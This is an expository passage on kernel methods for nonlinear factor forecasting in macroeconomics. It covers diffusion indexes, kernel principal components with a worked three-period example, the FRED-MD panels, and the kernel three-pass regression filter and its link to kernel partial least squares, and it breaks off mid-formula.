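# Kernel Methods for Nonlinear Factor Forecasting in Economics

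## Forecasting with factors and the idea of a kernel

Kernel methods for nonlinear factor forecasting are econometric techniques for forecasting one series, such as inflation or employment, from a large table of other series. The forecaster first compresses the table into a few summary series, called factors, and then regresses the target on them. In the standard version, each factor is a weighted sum of the predictors. Kernel methods allow factors to be nonlinear functions of the predictors with little extra computation.

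The compression is necessary because the data contain many series relative to the number of periods. An economist who wants to forecast US inflation can download about 120 monthly series on output, jobs, prices and interest rates, but often has only a few hundred months of data, or fewer, for estimation. This table of T periods by N series is the predictor panel. If N exceeds T, an ordinary regression of the target on every predictor has no unique solution. If N is smaller than T, a solution exists, but the mean squared forecast error rises with N, as Bai and Ng point out in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* (2006 working paper, published in the Journal of Econometrics in 2008). Searching for the best subset is also infeasible, since 120 predictors have 2¹²⁰ subsets, which is more than 10³⁶.

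In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson summarised 215 predictors in a small number of estimated factors, which they called diffusion indexes, and used them to forecast eight monthly US series 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The term is older than their method. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, trace it to the business-cycle research of Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell in the 1940s. Burns and Mitchell summarised the direction of a group of series by scoring each one 100 if it rose, 0 if it fell and 50 if it did not change.

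### The diffusion index model

The model has two equations. The factor equation describes the panel, and the forecasting equation describes the target:

xₜ = ΛFₜ + eₜ

yₜ₊ₕ = α'Wₜ + β'Fₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

Here xₜ is the list of N predictor readings in period t, and Fₜ holds the r factors, with r far smaller than N. The N by r table Λ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each predictor moves with each factor, and eₜ holds the variation specific to each predictor. In the forecasting equation, yₜ₊ₕ is the target h periods ahead, and Wₜ holds a constant and lags (past values) of the target. A prime marks a transpose, so β'Fₜ is a weighted sum of the factors. The equation links today's factors directly to the outcome h periods later, without chaining one-month forecasts. For a growing series such as industrial production, the outcome is usually average growth over the whole horizon, (1/h)·ln(Yₜ₊ₕ/Yₜ),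 where Y is the level of the series.

The factors are unobserved, so the forecaster has to estimate them, usually by principal components. The forecaster scales every predictor to have mean zero and equal variance, stacks the observations in a T by N matrix X, and chooses the factors F and loadings Λ that minimize the sum of squared differences between X and FΛ'. The loadings are the r eigenvectors of the N by N matrix X'X with the largest eigenvalues, and multiplying X by them gives the factors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The forecaster then estimates the forecasting equation by least squares. Flipping a factor's sign or rotating the factors leaves the forecast unchanged, because the regression coefficients adjust to compensate.

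There is a second way to reach the same factors, and kernel methods depend on it. Suppose v is an eigenvector of X'X with eigenvalue λ, so that X'Xv = λv. Multiply both sides by X:

XX'(Xv) = λ(Xv)

The factor Xv is therefore itself an eigenvector of the T by T matrix XX'. Each entry of XX' is the inner product of two periods, found by multiplying their values for each predictor and adding the results. So a forecaster could recover the factors from these inner products alone, without the original panel.

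In McCracken and Ng's panel of 134 monthly US series, eight factors account for 47.6% of the total variation. The first, which follows output and employment, accounts for 15.9%. When they added this first factor to forecasts that otherwise used only the target's own past, the squared error from 1970 to 2014 fell significantly for industrial production and employment at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. The gain for consumer prices disappeared in the samples that began in 1990 and 2008.

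Stock and Watson, in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, proved that as N and T both grow, the forecast from estimated factors converges to the forecast based on the true factors. This result requires factors that are strong throughout the panel. Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, question whether macroeconomic panels always meet that condition. They also stress that the principal components that best fit the panel may not best fit the target.

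### What a linear factor misses

A more basic limitation of a weighted sum is that it can miss a nonlinear relationship, however much data is available. For example, a very high ratio of inventories to sales may mean that goods are piling up unsold, and a very low one may mean that firms cannot get supplies. Suppose that output falls after both. Let x be the standardised ratio, with a distribution symmetric around zero, and let the target be y = −x². The covariance of x and y is then −E(x³), which is zero by symmetry. The slope in a regression of y on x is therefore zero, even though x determines y exactly. Combining x with other predictors in a linear factor does not help unless one of them tracks x².

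Bai and Ng proposed two remedies, both quadratic. In squared principal components (SPC), the forecaster adds the square of every predictor to the panel, which doubles it from N to 2N columns, and extracts principal components from the enlarged panel. The factors become nonlinear functions of the predictors, while the forecasting equation stays linear. Their other remedy, PC², leaves the factors alone and puts their squares into the forecasting equation:

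yₜ₊ₕ = α'Wₜ + β₁'Fₜ + β₂'Fₜ² + εₜ₊ₕ

PC² and SPC make different assumptions about where the curvature lies. If a factor f = ax₁ + bx₂ is built from two predictors, its square is a²x₁² + 2abx₁x₂ + b²x₂². PC² therefore includes the cross-product x₁x₂, but the linear loadings a and b fix its weight relative to the squares. SPC can weight the two squares freely but has no cross-product. In the inventory example, PC² helps only if the ratio weighs heavily in a leading factor, while SPC helps only if the squared ratio moves with enough other columns to show up in a leading component.

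Bai and Ng tested both on US inflation, using 132 monthly series from 1960 to 2003 (T = 528), and compared the errors with those of a four-lag autoregression. In every subsample and at every horizon, the most accurate method included some nonlinear term. At 6, 12 and 24 months, the most consistently accurate method applied SPC to only the 30 columns that a selection algorithm had ranked highest for inflation, so its accuracy is partly due to the selection, not to the squared terms alone. Kutateladze (2021), in *The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling*, later ran SPC and PC² without any such selection and found both clearly worse than ordinary principal components. Bai and Ng had warned that adding noisy columns can make the factor estimates worse.

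The quadratic approach also scales badly. Bai and Ng included the cross-products in an earlier version of their paper, then dropped them because the computation was demanding and the forecasts were not noticeably better. With 132 predictors, the levels, squares and distinct cross-products come to 8,910 columns. Adding cubes and triple products would raise the count to hundreds of thousands.

### The kernel trick

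A kernel makes it possible to work with such columns without ever writing them down. The smallest useful case has two predictors. Let x = (x₁, x₂) be the readings in one period and z = (z₁, z₂) the readings in another, and define the feature map

φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁·x₂, x₂²)

which turns two predictors into three features. The inner product of the two transformed periods is

φ(x)'φ(z) = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂² = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = (x'z)²

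The √2 makes the middle term match the cross term in the expansion of (x'z)². With x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), transforming both vectors and then taking their inner product gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring the ordinary inner product gives the same result, (3 + 2)² = 25. The function k(x, z) = (x'z)² is a kernel. It gives the inner product of two periods' transformed predictors, which measures their similarity, without computing the transformation.

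A classification example from Kutateladze shows why these features help a linear method. Points inside a circle of radius 0.5 belong to one class and points outside it to another, so no straight line separates them. In the feature space, the circle x₁² + x₂² = 0.25 becomes the condition that the first and third features sum to 0.25, which defines a plane that a linear method can find. The inventory problem is similar because "far from normal in either direction" is a nonlinear condition on x but a linear one on x².

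The amount of computation saved grows quickly with N. For 120 predictors, (x'z)² corresponds to M = 7,260 features and (x'z)³ to 295,240, but computing either kernel still takes only one inner product of 120 terms and one power. Using (x'z + 1)² instead of (x'z)² adds the original linear terms to the quadratic ones. M is infinite for some kernels, including the RBF kernel, in which similarity falls with distance.

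Not every measure of similarity will do. A symmetric function k is a valid kernel if it is positive semi-definite, which means that for any set of periods and any real numbers c₁, …, c_T,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

Any function that is an inner product of features meets the condition, because the double sum is then the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ), which cannot be negative. Conversely, every function that meets the condition is an inner product in some feature space, even if no one can write out the feature map. This is a 1950 theorem of Nachman Aronszajn, which Kutateladze invokes. A function that fails the condition could produce a "factor" with negative variance.

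Kernels make it practical to use very many features because of the second route to principal components. Let Φ be the T by M matrix that holds the M features of every period. The direct route needs the eigenvectors of Φ'Φ, an M by M matrix that has nearly 53 million cells with 7,260 features and is impossible to store with infinitely many. The second route needs only ΦΦ', the T by T table of inner products between periods, and the kernel gives each of its entries directly. This table is the Gram matrix, and K will denote its centred form, which corresponds to features with mean zero. For ten years of monthly data it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells, whatever M is, though there are still only 120 outcomes to learn from. The same substitution works for any method that uses the predictors only through inner products, such as ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients.

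### The data panels and the measures of accuracy

Most of the forecasting tests on US data use one of two public panels. FRED-MD is a monthly panel that McCracken and Ng built with the data staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It follows the coverage of the panels that Stock and Watson had assembled, largely from a subscription database whose licence prohibited redistribution. It began with 134 series reaching back to January 1959. By the count in macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, a software package's guide to the data, the panel had 126 series and 807 months in the spring of 2026:

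| Group | Series |
|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 |
| Labor market | 31 |
| Housing | 10 |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 |
| Money and credit | 13 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 |
| Prices | 20 |
| Stock market | 4 |

The number of series varies from study to study because agencies discontinue some and withdraw others. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a log that lists the removal of seven purchasing-manager indexes in June 2016.

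The quarterly companion, which McCracken and Ng (2021) describe in *FRED-QD*, adds national accounts data such as GDP. It has 248 series in 14 groups, also starting in 1959. At publication it had at most 242 quarters, so N exceeded T. Seven factors account for 0.497 of its variation.

Both panels come with a transformation code for each series, specifying whether to take logs, differences or both to remove any trend. All 20 price series in FRED-MD get the second difference of the log, which is roughly the change in the inflation rate. The codes are recommendations, and changing them affects the results. McCracken and Ng usually forecast prices better when they use statistical tests to choose the codes. When estimating factors, they treat any reading more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing, and fill gaps with values implied by the factors.

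An out-of-sample test imitates a forecaster working through history. With a rolling window, the researcher estimates the model on a fixed number of recent periods, forecasts h periods ahead, then moves the window forward one period and repeats. Kutateladze uses windows of 120 − h months and evaluates forecasts for the 604 months from January 1970 to April 2020. An expanding window keeps all the earlier data instead. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, prefer it because more data may make the more flexible models more stable, although a rolling window has the advantage of dropping periods when the economy worked differently. With either window, the researcher must choose the number of factors, the lags and any kernel settings from data inside the window. Agencies also revise their figures, so a test that uses a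 single recent release doesn't fully reproduce what a forecaster would have known. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly vintages, which are files of the data as they stood at the time, back to August 1999 for the monthly panel.

Two measures of accuracy recur. The mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is the average of (y − ŷ)² over all the forecasts ŷ, and the MSPE ratio divides a method's MSPE by that of a benchmark. A ratio of 0.90 means a squared error 10% below the benchmark's. Benchmarks differ, though: Bai and Ng divide by the error of an autoregression, Kutateladze by that of a linear diffusion index forecast, so 0.90 in one study is not 0.90 in the other. The out-of-sample R² is

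R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the historical mean of the target. It equals one minus the MSPE ratio with that mean as the benchmark, and it turns negative when a method does worse than the mean. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use a version for single forecasts, which divides each squared error by the target's average squared deviation from its mean.

Most studies assess differences in accuracy with the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average gap between two methods' losses differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test compares only two methods at a time, and forecasting studies make many comparisons. When McCracken and Ng compared factors from FRED-MD with factors from older panels, 9 of 96 differences were significant at the 5% level, compared with the roughly five expected by chance alone.

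## How kernel principal components are computed

Kernel principal components are the directions in which the transformed predictors vary most. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) introduced the method in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* and tried it on handwritten digits. Each image had 16 by 16 pixels, so the products of five pixels alone gave about 10¹⁰ features. Giovannelli (2012), in *Nonlinear Forecasting Using Large Datasets*, proposed the method for economic factors, with 131 predictors for the US and 259 for the euro area. Kutateladze (2022), in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, added consistency results and a test on FRED-MD.

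Kernel factors replace the linear ones in the diffusion index forecast, and the forecasting equation can stay linear. Giovannelli also tried replacing that equation with a neural network, to learn whether any nonlinearity lies in the factors or in their relationship to the target. Outside economics, combining kernel components with a linear regression is called kernel principal component regression. *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) shows that two existing tests of whether one series helps to predict another are special cases of this method.

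### From features to periods

Assume for now that each column of the feature matrix Φ has mean zero. The directions of greatest variation are the eigenvectors V of Φ'Φ:

Φ'ΦV = λV

V has M entries, but the left side is Φ' times the T numbers in ΦV, which makes it a weighted sum of the periods' feature vectors. Dividing by λ, when λ is not zero, gives

V = Φ'a = Σₜ aₜφ(xₜ), where a = ΦV/λ

Every direction with any variation is therefore a combination of observed periods, and the problem has T unknowns instead of M. Substituting Φ'a for V in the first equation, multiplying both sides by Φ and writing K for ΦΦ' gives

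K²a = λKa

Any solution of the simpler equation Ka = λa also solves this one. We can't simply cancel a K from each side, because centring always gives K an eigenvalue of zero, so it has no inverse. Schölkopf and colleagues justify the simplification in an appendix. The extra solutions differ from those of the simpler equation only by vectors b with Kb = 0. Adding such a vector leaves V unchanged, because the squared length of Φ'b is b'Kb = 0.

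It remains to fix the scale. V has length one if a'Ka = λa'a = 1. If u is an eigenvector of K with length one, this means a = u/√λ. The factor scores are then

f = ΦV = ΦΦ'a = Ka = √λ·u

The forecaster needs only the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K. The squared scores of each factor sum to its eigenvalue λ, which therefore measures how much of the variation in feature space the factor accounts for. Different factors are uncorrelated. With the kernel k(x, z) = x'z, the procedure returns ordinary principal components. Econometricians already knew how to compute these from a T by T matrix, a method Kutateladze traces back to at least a 1993 paper by Gregory Connor and Robert Korajczyk.

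### Centring

Standardising the predictors does not centre the features. A predictor with mean zero, for example, has a square with a positive mean. The forecaster can't subtract the feature means directly without the features, but can get the same result from the kernel values. Let G be the uncentred Gram matrix, with entries k(xₛ, xₜ), and let J be a T by T matrix in which every entry is 1/T. Multiplying a matrix of features by I − J removes its column means, so

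K = (I − J)G(I − J) = G − JG − GJ + JGJ

For a single pair of periods, this is

Kₛₜ = Gₛₜ − ḡₛ − ḡₜ + ḡ

where ḡₛ is the average of row s of G and ḡ is the average of all its entries. With an RBF kernel every entry of G is positive, and so the leading eigenvector of an uncentred G has entries of one sign only. The first factor would then largely duplicate the constant that the forecasting equation already contains.

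### A three-period example

Suppose that there is one predictor, that it takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in three periods, and that the kernel is RBF with γ = 1, so k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²). Periods one unit apart have similarity e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and the two extremes have similarity e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. The uncentred Gram matrix is:

| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.462 |
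| x = 0 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.579 |
| x = 1 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.462 |

The average of all nine entries is 0.501. The top left entry of K is therefore 1 − 0.462 − 0.462 + 0.501 = 0.577, and the same calculation for the other cells gives:

| K | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0.577 | −0.172 | −0.405 |
| x = 0 | −0.172 | 0.344 | −0.172 |
| x = 1 | −0.405 | −0.172 | 0.577 |

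K has two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, (1, 0, −1) with eigenvalue 0.98 and (1, −2, 1) with eigenvalue 0.52. The third eigenvector, (1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue zero because K is centred. The first factor accounts for 66% of the variation in feature space and the second for 34%.

Now let the target be x², which is the inventory example with its sign reversed. The table shows the factor scores, with the sign of the first chosen so that it rises with x, and the fitted values from a regression with a constant:

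| x | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Target x² | Fitted, factor 1 only | Fitted, both factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first factor is a multiple of x and the second is a multiple of x² minus its mean. All the information about the target is in the second factor, so a forecaster who keeps only the first predicts the target's average in every period, just as they would with no predictor. The useful factor comes second because the ranking depends on variation in feature space and ignores the target. A supervised kernel projection, which uses the target, finds the useful direction at once in these three periods. A constant and two factors can fit any three numbers exactly, so the perfect fit in the last column is not a sign of forecasting skill.

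### Differently scaled scores

Published formulas for the scores differ in how they scale the eigenvector u. The version above follows Schölkopf and colleagues and uses √λ·u. Kutateladze's main estimator is KU, where U holds the unit-length eigenvectors, so each factor is λu. Econometricians often use √T·u instead. In the example, the second factor is (1, −2, 1) multiplied by 0.29 under the first formula, 0.21 under the second and 0.71 under the third.

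The choice makes no difference to the forecast. The regression slopes are 1.14, 1.58 and 0.47, and in all three cases slope times factor is (1/3)(1, −2, 1). Kutateladze proves this in general for the second and third versions. Least squares fitted values are Py, where P = F(F'F)⁻¹F' is the matrix that projects the target onto the space spanned by the factors. Rescaling the factors means replacing F with FD, where D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and

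FD(DF'FD)⁻¹DF' = F(F'F)⁻¹F'

because the D's cancel. A factor may even change sign from one estimation window to the next, provided that the forecaster re-estimates the regression as well. Scaling does start to matter if the regression penalises large coefficients, because a factor with small scores then needs a large, heavily penalised slope.

### The score of a new period

In a standard diffusion index forecast, the latest month is already part of the panel. The forecaster computes scores for all T periods, estimates the regression on the periods whose outcomes are known, and then puts the score for period T into the fitted regression to produce the forecast. The forecaster needs a separate formula only to score new data while keeping the old weights.

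For a new reading x*, the forecaster computes its similarity to each of the T old periods and applies the weights a:

f(x*) = Σₜ aₜ(k(x*, xₜ) − ḡₜ)

Schölkopf and colleagues' general formula has two more centring terms, but they drop out here because the weights of each factor with a positive eigenvalue sum to zero. The averages ḡₜ come from the old window, so the new period does not affect its own centring.

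In the three-period example, a new reading of 0.5 has similarities of 0.105, 0.779 and 0.779 to the old periods, which give factor scores of 0.48 and −0.25. The regression on both factors predicts 0.38, a fair approximation of the true square, 0.25, given only three observations. For a reading of 4, it predicts 0.82 instead of 16, because the reading's similarity to all three periods is almost zero and its scores are therefore close to those of any other distant reading. An RBF factor can interpolate between the kinds of month in the window, but it provides almost no information about a month unlike any of them.

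### Computing cost

Filling in the Gram matrix takes T(T + 1)/2 kernel evaluations, each requiring about N multiplications. Finding all the eigenvectors takes on the order of T³ operations, regardless of N. Doubling the number of predictors therefore doubles only the work of filling in the matrix. Doubling the number of periods multiplies that work by about four and the work of finding the eigenvectors by eight. For ordinary principal components computed from the N by N matrix X'X, the work of finding the eigenvectors depends on the number of predictors instead.

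In Kutateladze's test, the panel had 128 series, more than the number of months in each window, so the kernel version ran slightly faster than the linear one. The full test of six models, eight targets and seven horizons took a few hours. The method involves no iterative training, so unlike a neural network it cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

Kernel principal components are harder to compute for very long samples, because K has a row and a column for every observation. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They built K from a subset of 3,000 of their digit images, and they also suggest computing only the leading eigenvectors. Macroeconomists rarely need either shortcut, since all 807 months of FRED-MD give a matrix of only about 650,000 cells.

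### How many factors to keep

Linear principal component analysis gives at most N factors from N predictors, but kernel principal component analysis can give up to T − 1. In the example, one predictor gave two factors. The forecaster must choose how many components to keep, and the usual reason for dropping the last ones is that they are mostly noise. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around a parabola. With a quadratic kernel, the third component accounted for 3.4% of the variance and mainly captured the scatter.

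In their digit experiment, however, the error rate of a linear classifier using components from a fifth-degree kernel fell from 9.1% with 32 components to 4.0% with 2,048. With linear components, the error rate never fell below 8.6%. But they had thousands of labelled images to train the classifier. A forecaster with 120 months of data cannot estimate anywhere near 2,048 coefficients by least squares.

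Some rules for choosing the number of components, r, use only the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue ratio criterion picks the r that maximises λᵣ/λᵣ₊₁, the relative drop from one eigenvalue to the next. *Dynamic Factor Models* (2023), a history of the field, describes it as a variant of the "often decried" scree test, in which the researcher looks for a clear break in the eigenvalues. *Classification of local ultraluminous infrared galaxies and quasars* (2022), which applies kernel components to astronomy, lists the number of components among the method's open problems and also chooses it by a gap in the eigenvalues. These rules don't take the forecast target into account, and neither does the ranking of the components. With a kernel, the eigenvalues also change with γ, so the selected r depends on the forecaster's choice of γ.

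Kutateladze instead uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which does involve the target. The usual form for a regression with p coefficients is

BIC = T·ln(RSS/T) + p·ln T

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and the forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. With T = 120, one more coefficient has to reduce the RSS by about 3.9% to be worth including. In each window and at each horizon, Kutateladze chooses the number of factors, the lags of the factors and the lags of the target together, with a maximum of six for each.

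In the three-period example, BIC can select the second factor only if the search covers every number of factors up to the maximum. A search that adds one factor at a time and stops at the first failure would end at the first factor, which is useless, and never reach the second. BIC also cannot select a factor that ranks below the maximum, however useful it is.

For linear factors this may not be a serious problem. Giovannelli and Proietti (2016), in *On the selection of common factors for macroeconomic forecasting*, forecast eight US variables from 121 quarterly series and found that the first few factors held most of the relevant information. Lower-ranked factors contributed significantly only for real personal income, although leaving out some of the leading factors sometimes improved the forecast considerably. Whether this also holds for kernel factors is less clear, because they come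 from a much larger space. Hauzenberger, Huber and Klieber (2023), in *Real-time inflation forecasting using non-linear dimension reduction techniques*, treat the number of factors as crucial to accuracy and report results for 5, 15 and 30.

### Why the factors are hard to interpret

A linear factor has one loading for each series. McCracken and Ng could link their first factor to output and employment because those series moved with it. A kernel factor instead has one weight for each period. The second factor in the example is high in months that resemble x = −1 or x = 1 and low in months that resemble x = 0. A forecaster can look up which past months have the largest weights, but cannot tell from the weights which series matter.

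Correlating the factor with each series doesn't solve the problem. Factor 2 depends only on x, yet its correlation with x over the three periods is zero, because it falls as x rises from −1 to 0 and rises again as x goes from 0 to 1. With many predictors, the effect of one generally depends on the values of all the others. An RBF kernel also uses only the distances between periods, so rotating the axes of the data leaves the components unchanged, as Schölkopf and colleagues note. A forecaster could therefore replace the N series with the N mixtures of them that a rotation produces and get the same factors.

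A factor usually can't be described by a typical month, meaning a set of predictor readings whose features point in the direction V, because V is a mixture of many periods' features and need not match the features of any single set of readings. Approximate solutions exist for some kernels, but Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, describe them as typically numerically unstable.

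Their partial remedy, designed for genetic data, ranks the original variables by how far a small change in each would move each observation along the leading components. This is faster than an older method that shuffles one variable at a time and measures the change in the Gram matrix. Applied to an economic panel, the ranking could show that interest rates matter a great deal to the leading factors, but not in which direction, because it uses only the size of the movement. It also would not show whether those factors help to forecast the target.

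Hauzenberger and colleagues use the same name for a different construction, which does keep a weight for each series. They apply the kernel to pairs of series instead of pairs of periods, take the eigenvectors of the resulting N by N matrix, and multiply the original panel by them. The kernel affects the weights, but each factor is still a weighted sum of the predictors. With a single predictor x, a factor could only be a multiple of x, not x². Their results for kernel components therefore do not test the nonlinear factors that Giovannelli and Kutateladze proposed.

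## How kernel projections use the variable being forecast

Principal component analysis does not use the target, so a component can account for much of the panel's variation and still be useless for the forecast. Suppose that 100 of 120 series follow economic activity and the other 20 follow credit conditions, which are unrelated to activity. The activity factor accounts for about five times as much variation, so it is the first component. If the target depends only on credit, a forecaster who keeps one component learns nothing about the target. Keeping two solves the problem here, but a panel with ten strong irrelevant factors would require eleven components, each with a coefficient to estimate.

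A kernel adds many more directions that may be irrelevant. Rosipal and Trejo (2001), in *Kernel Partial Least Squares Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, compared each kernel component's eigenvalue with its contribution to the prediction. In one of their data sets, some components with small eigenvalues predicted well and some with large eigenvalues contributed little. They therefore kept a number of leading components and ranked the rest by t-statistic. A supervised kernel projection goes further and uses the target to build the factor itself.

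Some ways of supervising a linear factor do not carry over to kernels. *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction* (Peña and Yohai, 2025) describes scaled principal components, a method that regresses the target on each predictor separately, multiplies the predictor by its slope, and extracts components from the rescaled panel. Doing this in feature space would require rescaling every feature individually, but a kernel gives only the inner product over all of them. The three-pass regression filter avoids this problem.

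### The linear three-pass regression filter

Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *The three-pass regression filter*, divide the factors behind the panel into relevant ones, which drive both the predictors and the target, and irrelevant ones, which drive only the predictors. To separate them, the forecaster needs at least one proxy, a series that moves with the relevant factors and not with the irrelevant ones. It may also contain noise. The method consists of three sets of ordinary least squares regressions:

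1. For each predictor, regress its history on the proxies and keep the slopes. This takes N regressions over time.
2. For each period, regress that period's N predictor readings on the N sets of slopes from the first pass. The new slopes are the estimated factors for that period. This takes T regressions across predictors.
3. Regress the target h periods ahead on the estimated factors. This single regression gives the forecast.

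In the example, the target itself can serve as the proxy. If all 20 credit series rise with credit, the first pass gives them clearly positive slopes and gives the 100 activity series slopes near zero. The second pass compares the two groups in each month. Its slope is positive when credit expands, because the credit series are then above the rest, and negative when credit contracts and they fall below. Activity has almost no effect on this slope because it raises half of the 100 activity series and lowers the other half.

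The forecaster only has to specify the number of relevant factors, no matter how many irrelevant ones there are. Kelly and Pruitt also point out that separate regressions are easy to run with missing observations, whereas principal components require a more complicated procedure to fill the gaps.

### The kernel version

Jat and Padha (2024, revised 2025) apply the same three passes to the transformed predictors in *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter*. They assume that the M features, not the N original series, have a factor structure. The first pass runs one regression for each feature, and each regression in the second pass has M observations. The forecaster can't run these regressions when M is infinite or the feature map is unknown, but can still compute their result.

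The derivation is shortest with one proxy. With Φ again the centred feature matrix, let z̃ be the proxy minus its mean. The M slopes from the first pass are

s = Φ'z̃ / (z̃'z̃)

The second pass regresses each row of Φ on s, without a constant, which gives

f = Φs / (s's)

Substituting the first equation into the second, with K = ΦΦ', gives

f = Kz̃ · (z̃'z̃) / (z̃'Kz̃)

The features have disappeared, and the fraction is a single number that only scales the factor. With L proxies in a T by L matrix Z, each with its mean removed, the L factors are

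F = KZ(Z'KZ)⁻¹Z'Z

and the fitted values from the third pass are

ŷ = ȳ + KZ(Z'K²Z)⁻¹Z'Kỹ

where ỹ is the target minus its mean ȳ. The second term is the least squares projection of the target on the columns of KZ. Jat and Padha's own formula for the factors leaves one side of the Gram matrix uncentred. This shifts each factor by a constant, which the constant in the third pass absorbs.

Apart from the kernel, the only difference between Jat and Padha's filter and Kelly and Pruitt's is that Jat and Padha omit the constant in the second pass. Including the constant subtracts the average over all predictors in each period. The equivalent in feature space would be the average over all features, which cannot be computed from the kernel values. Jat and Padha assume that the average loading approaches zero as the panel grows. With a linear kernel, their method therefore gives Kelly and Pruitt's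 filter without the constant, and the two can produce different forecasts from the same panel.

### The target as its own proxy

Economic theory sometimes suggests a proxy. Jat and Padha use consumption and investment as proxies when they forecast GDP. For inflation they follow an example from Kelly and Pruitt based on the quantity theory of money, with GDP and the money supply as proxies. When theory offers no candidate, the forecaster can use the target itself. Up to scale, the factor is then

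f = Kỹ, or fₜ = Σₛ Kₜₛỹₛ

The factor for period t is a weighted sum of the outcomes that followed each period in the window. Each outcome is measured as a deviation from the average outcome and weighted by how similar its period is to period t. In an inflation forecast, for example, the factor is high if months similar to month t were usually followed by high inflation. Computing the factor requires one multiplication of a T by T matrix by a vector, which takes about T² operations, and no eigenvectors.

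Using the target has two practical consequences. First, the forecaster needs a different factor for each target and each horizon, while kernel principal components from one window serve them all. Second, the outcomes for the last h periods of the window are still unknown, so those periods cannot help to build the factor. The forecaster estimates it on the earlier periods and then computes the score of the latest period x* separately:

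f(x*) = Σₜ (k(x*, xₜ) − ḡₜ)ỹₜ

This is the formula for scoring a new period with kernel principal components, with ỹₜ in place of the weight aₜ.

In the three-period example with target x², subtracting the mean of 2/3 gives ỹ = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Multiplying by K gives

Kỹ = (0.17, −0.34, 0.17)

which is 0.52 times ỹ. The third-pass regression has a slope of 1.94 and reproduces the target exactly. Kernel principal components needed two factors for this.

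The example is unusually favourable, because the demeaned target happens to be an eigenvector of K. Most targets combine several eigenvectors, and K stretches each by a different amount. For the target x + x², the part that depends on x has eigenvalue 0.98 and the part that depends on x² has eigenvalue 0.52. The supervised factor is (−0.81, −0.34, 1.15), in which x has too much weight relative to x². The table compares the fitted values:

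| x | Target x + x² | First kernel principal component | One supervised factor | Two supervised factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2 |

The sum of squared errors is 0.67 with the first kernel principal component and 0.14 with one supervised factor. Adding the second supervised factor reduces the error to zero, but almost any second factor would do the same because there are only three observations.

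### Later factors and kernel partial least squares

To obtain more than one factor from the target, Jat and Padha use Kelly and Pruitt's algorithm for automatic proxies. The first proxy is the target y itself. The forecaster uses it to compute the fitted values ŷ₁, then takes the residual r₁ = y − ŷ₁ as the second proxy. Running the filter again with both proxies gives a new residual, which becomes the third proxy, and the process repeats until there are L proxies. Each new proxy is the part of the target left unexplained by the previous factors.

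This procedure is closely related to partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that became popular in chemistry, where a dataset may have far more variables than observations. PLS builds components from the covariance between the predictors and the target. Kelly and Pruitt show that linear PLS is a special case of their filter. Rosipal and Trejo developed a kernel version of PLS 23 years before the kernel three-pass filter.

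Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary vector u and repeats four steps until nothing changes: compute t = Ku, scale t to length one, compute c = ỹ't, and replace u with cỹ scaled to length one. With a single target, u is a multiple of ỹ after the first round, whatever its starting value. The first component is therefore

t = Kỹ / ‖Kỹ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is the one-proxy factor at a different scale, so the two methods give the same one-factor forecast. Repeated rounds matter only when the forecaster wants common components for several targets.

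For the next component, Rosipal and Trejo remove the first from both the Gram matrix and the target, a step known as deflation:

K₁ = (I − tt')K(I − tt')

r₁ = ỹ − t(t'ỹ)

The second component is K₁r₁, again scaled to length one. Since r₁ is uncorrelated with t, K₁r₁ equals (I − tt')Kr₁, which is Kr₁ without the part that t explains. The kernel filter bases its second factor on Kr₁ itself. Regressing on t and Kr₁ gives the same fitted values as regressing on t and K₁r₁, and the same argument applies to every later component. The kernel filter with L automatic proxies therefore gives the same forecasts as kernel PLS with L components.

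To forecast from a new period, the forecaster has to return to the original kernel values, because deflation changed the matrix from which the later components came. Let R hold the successive residuals, beginning with ỹ, let S hold the components, and let k* hold the new period's centred similarities to the old periods. The forecast is

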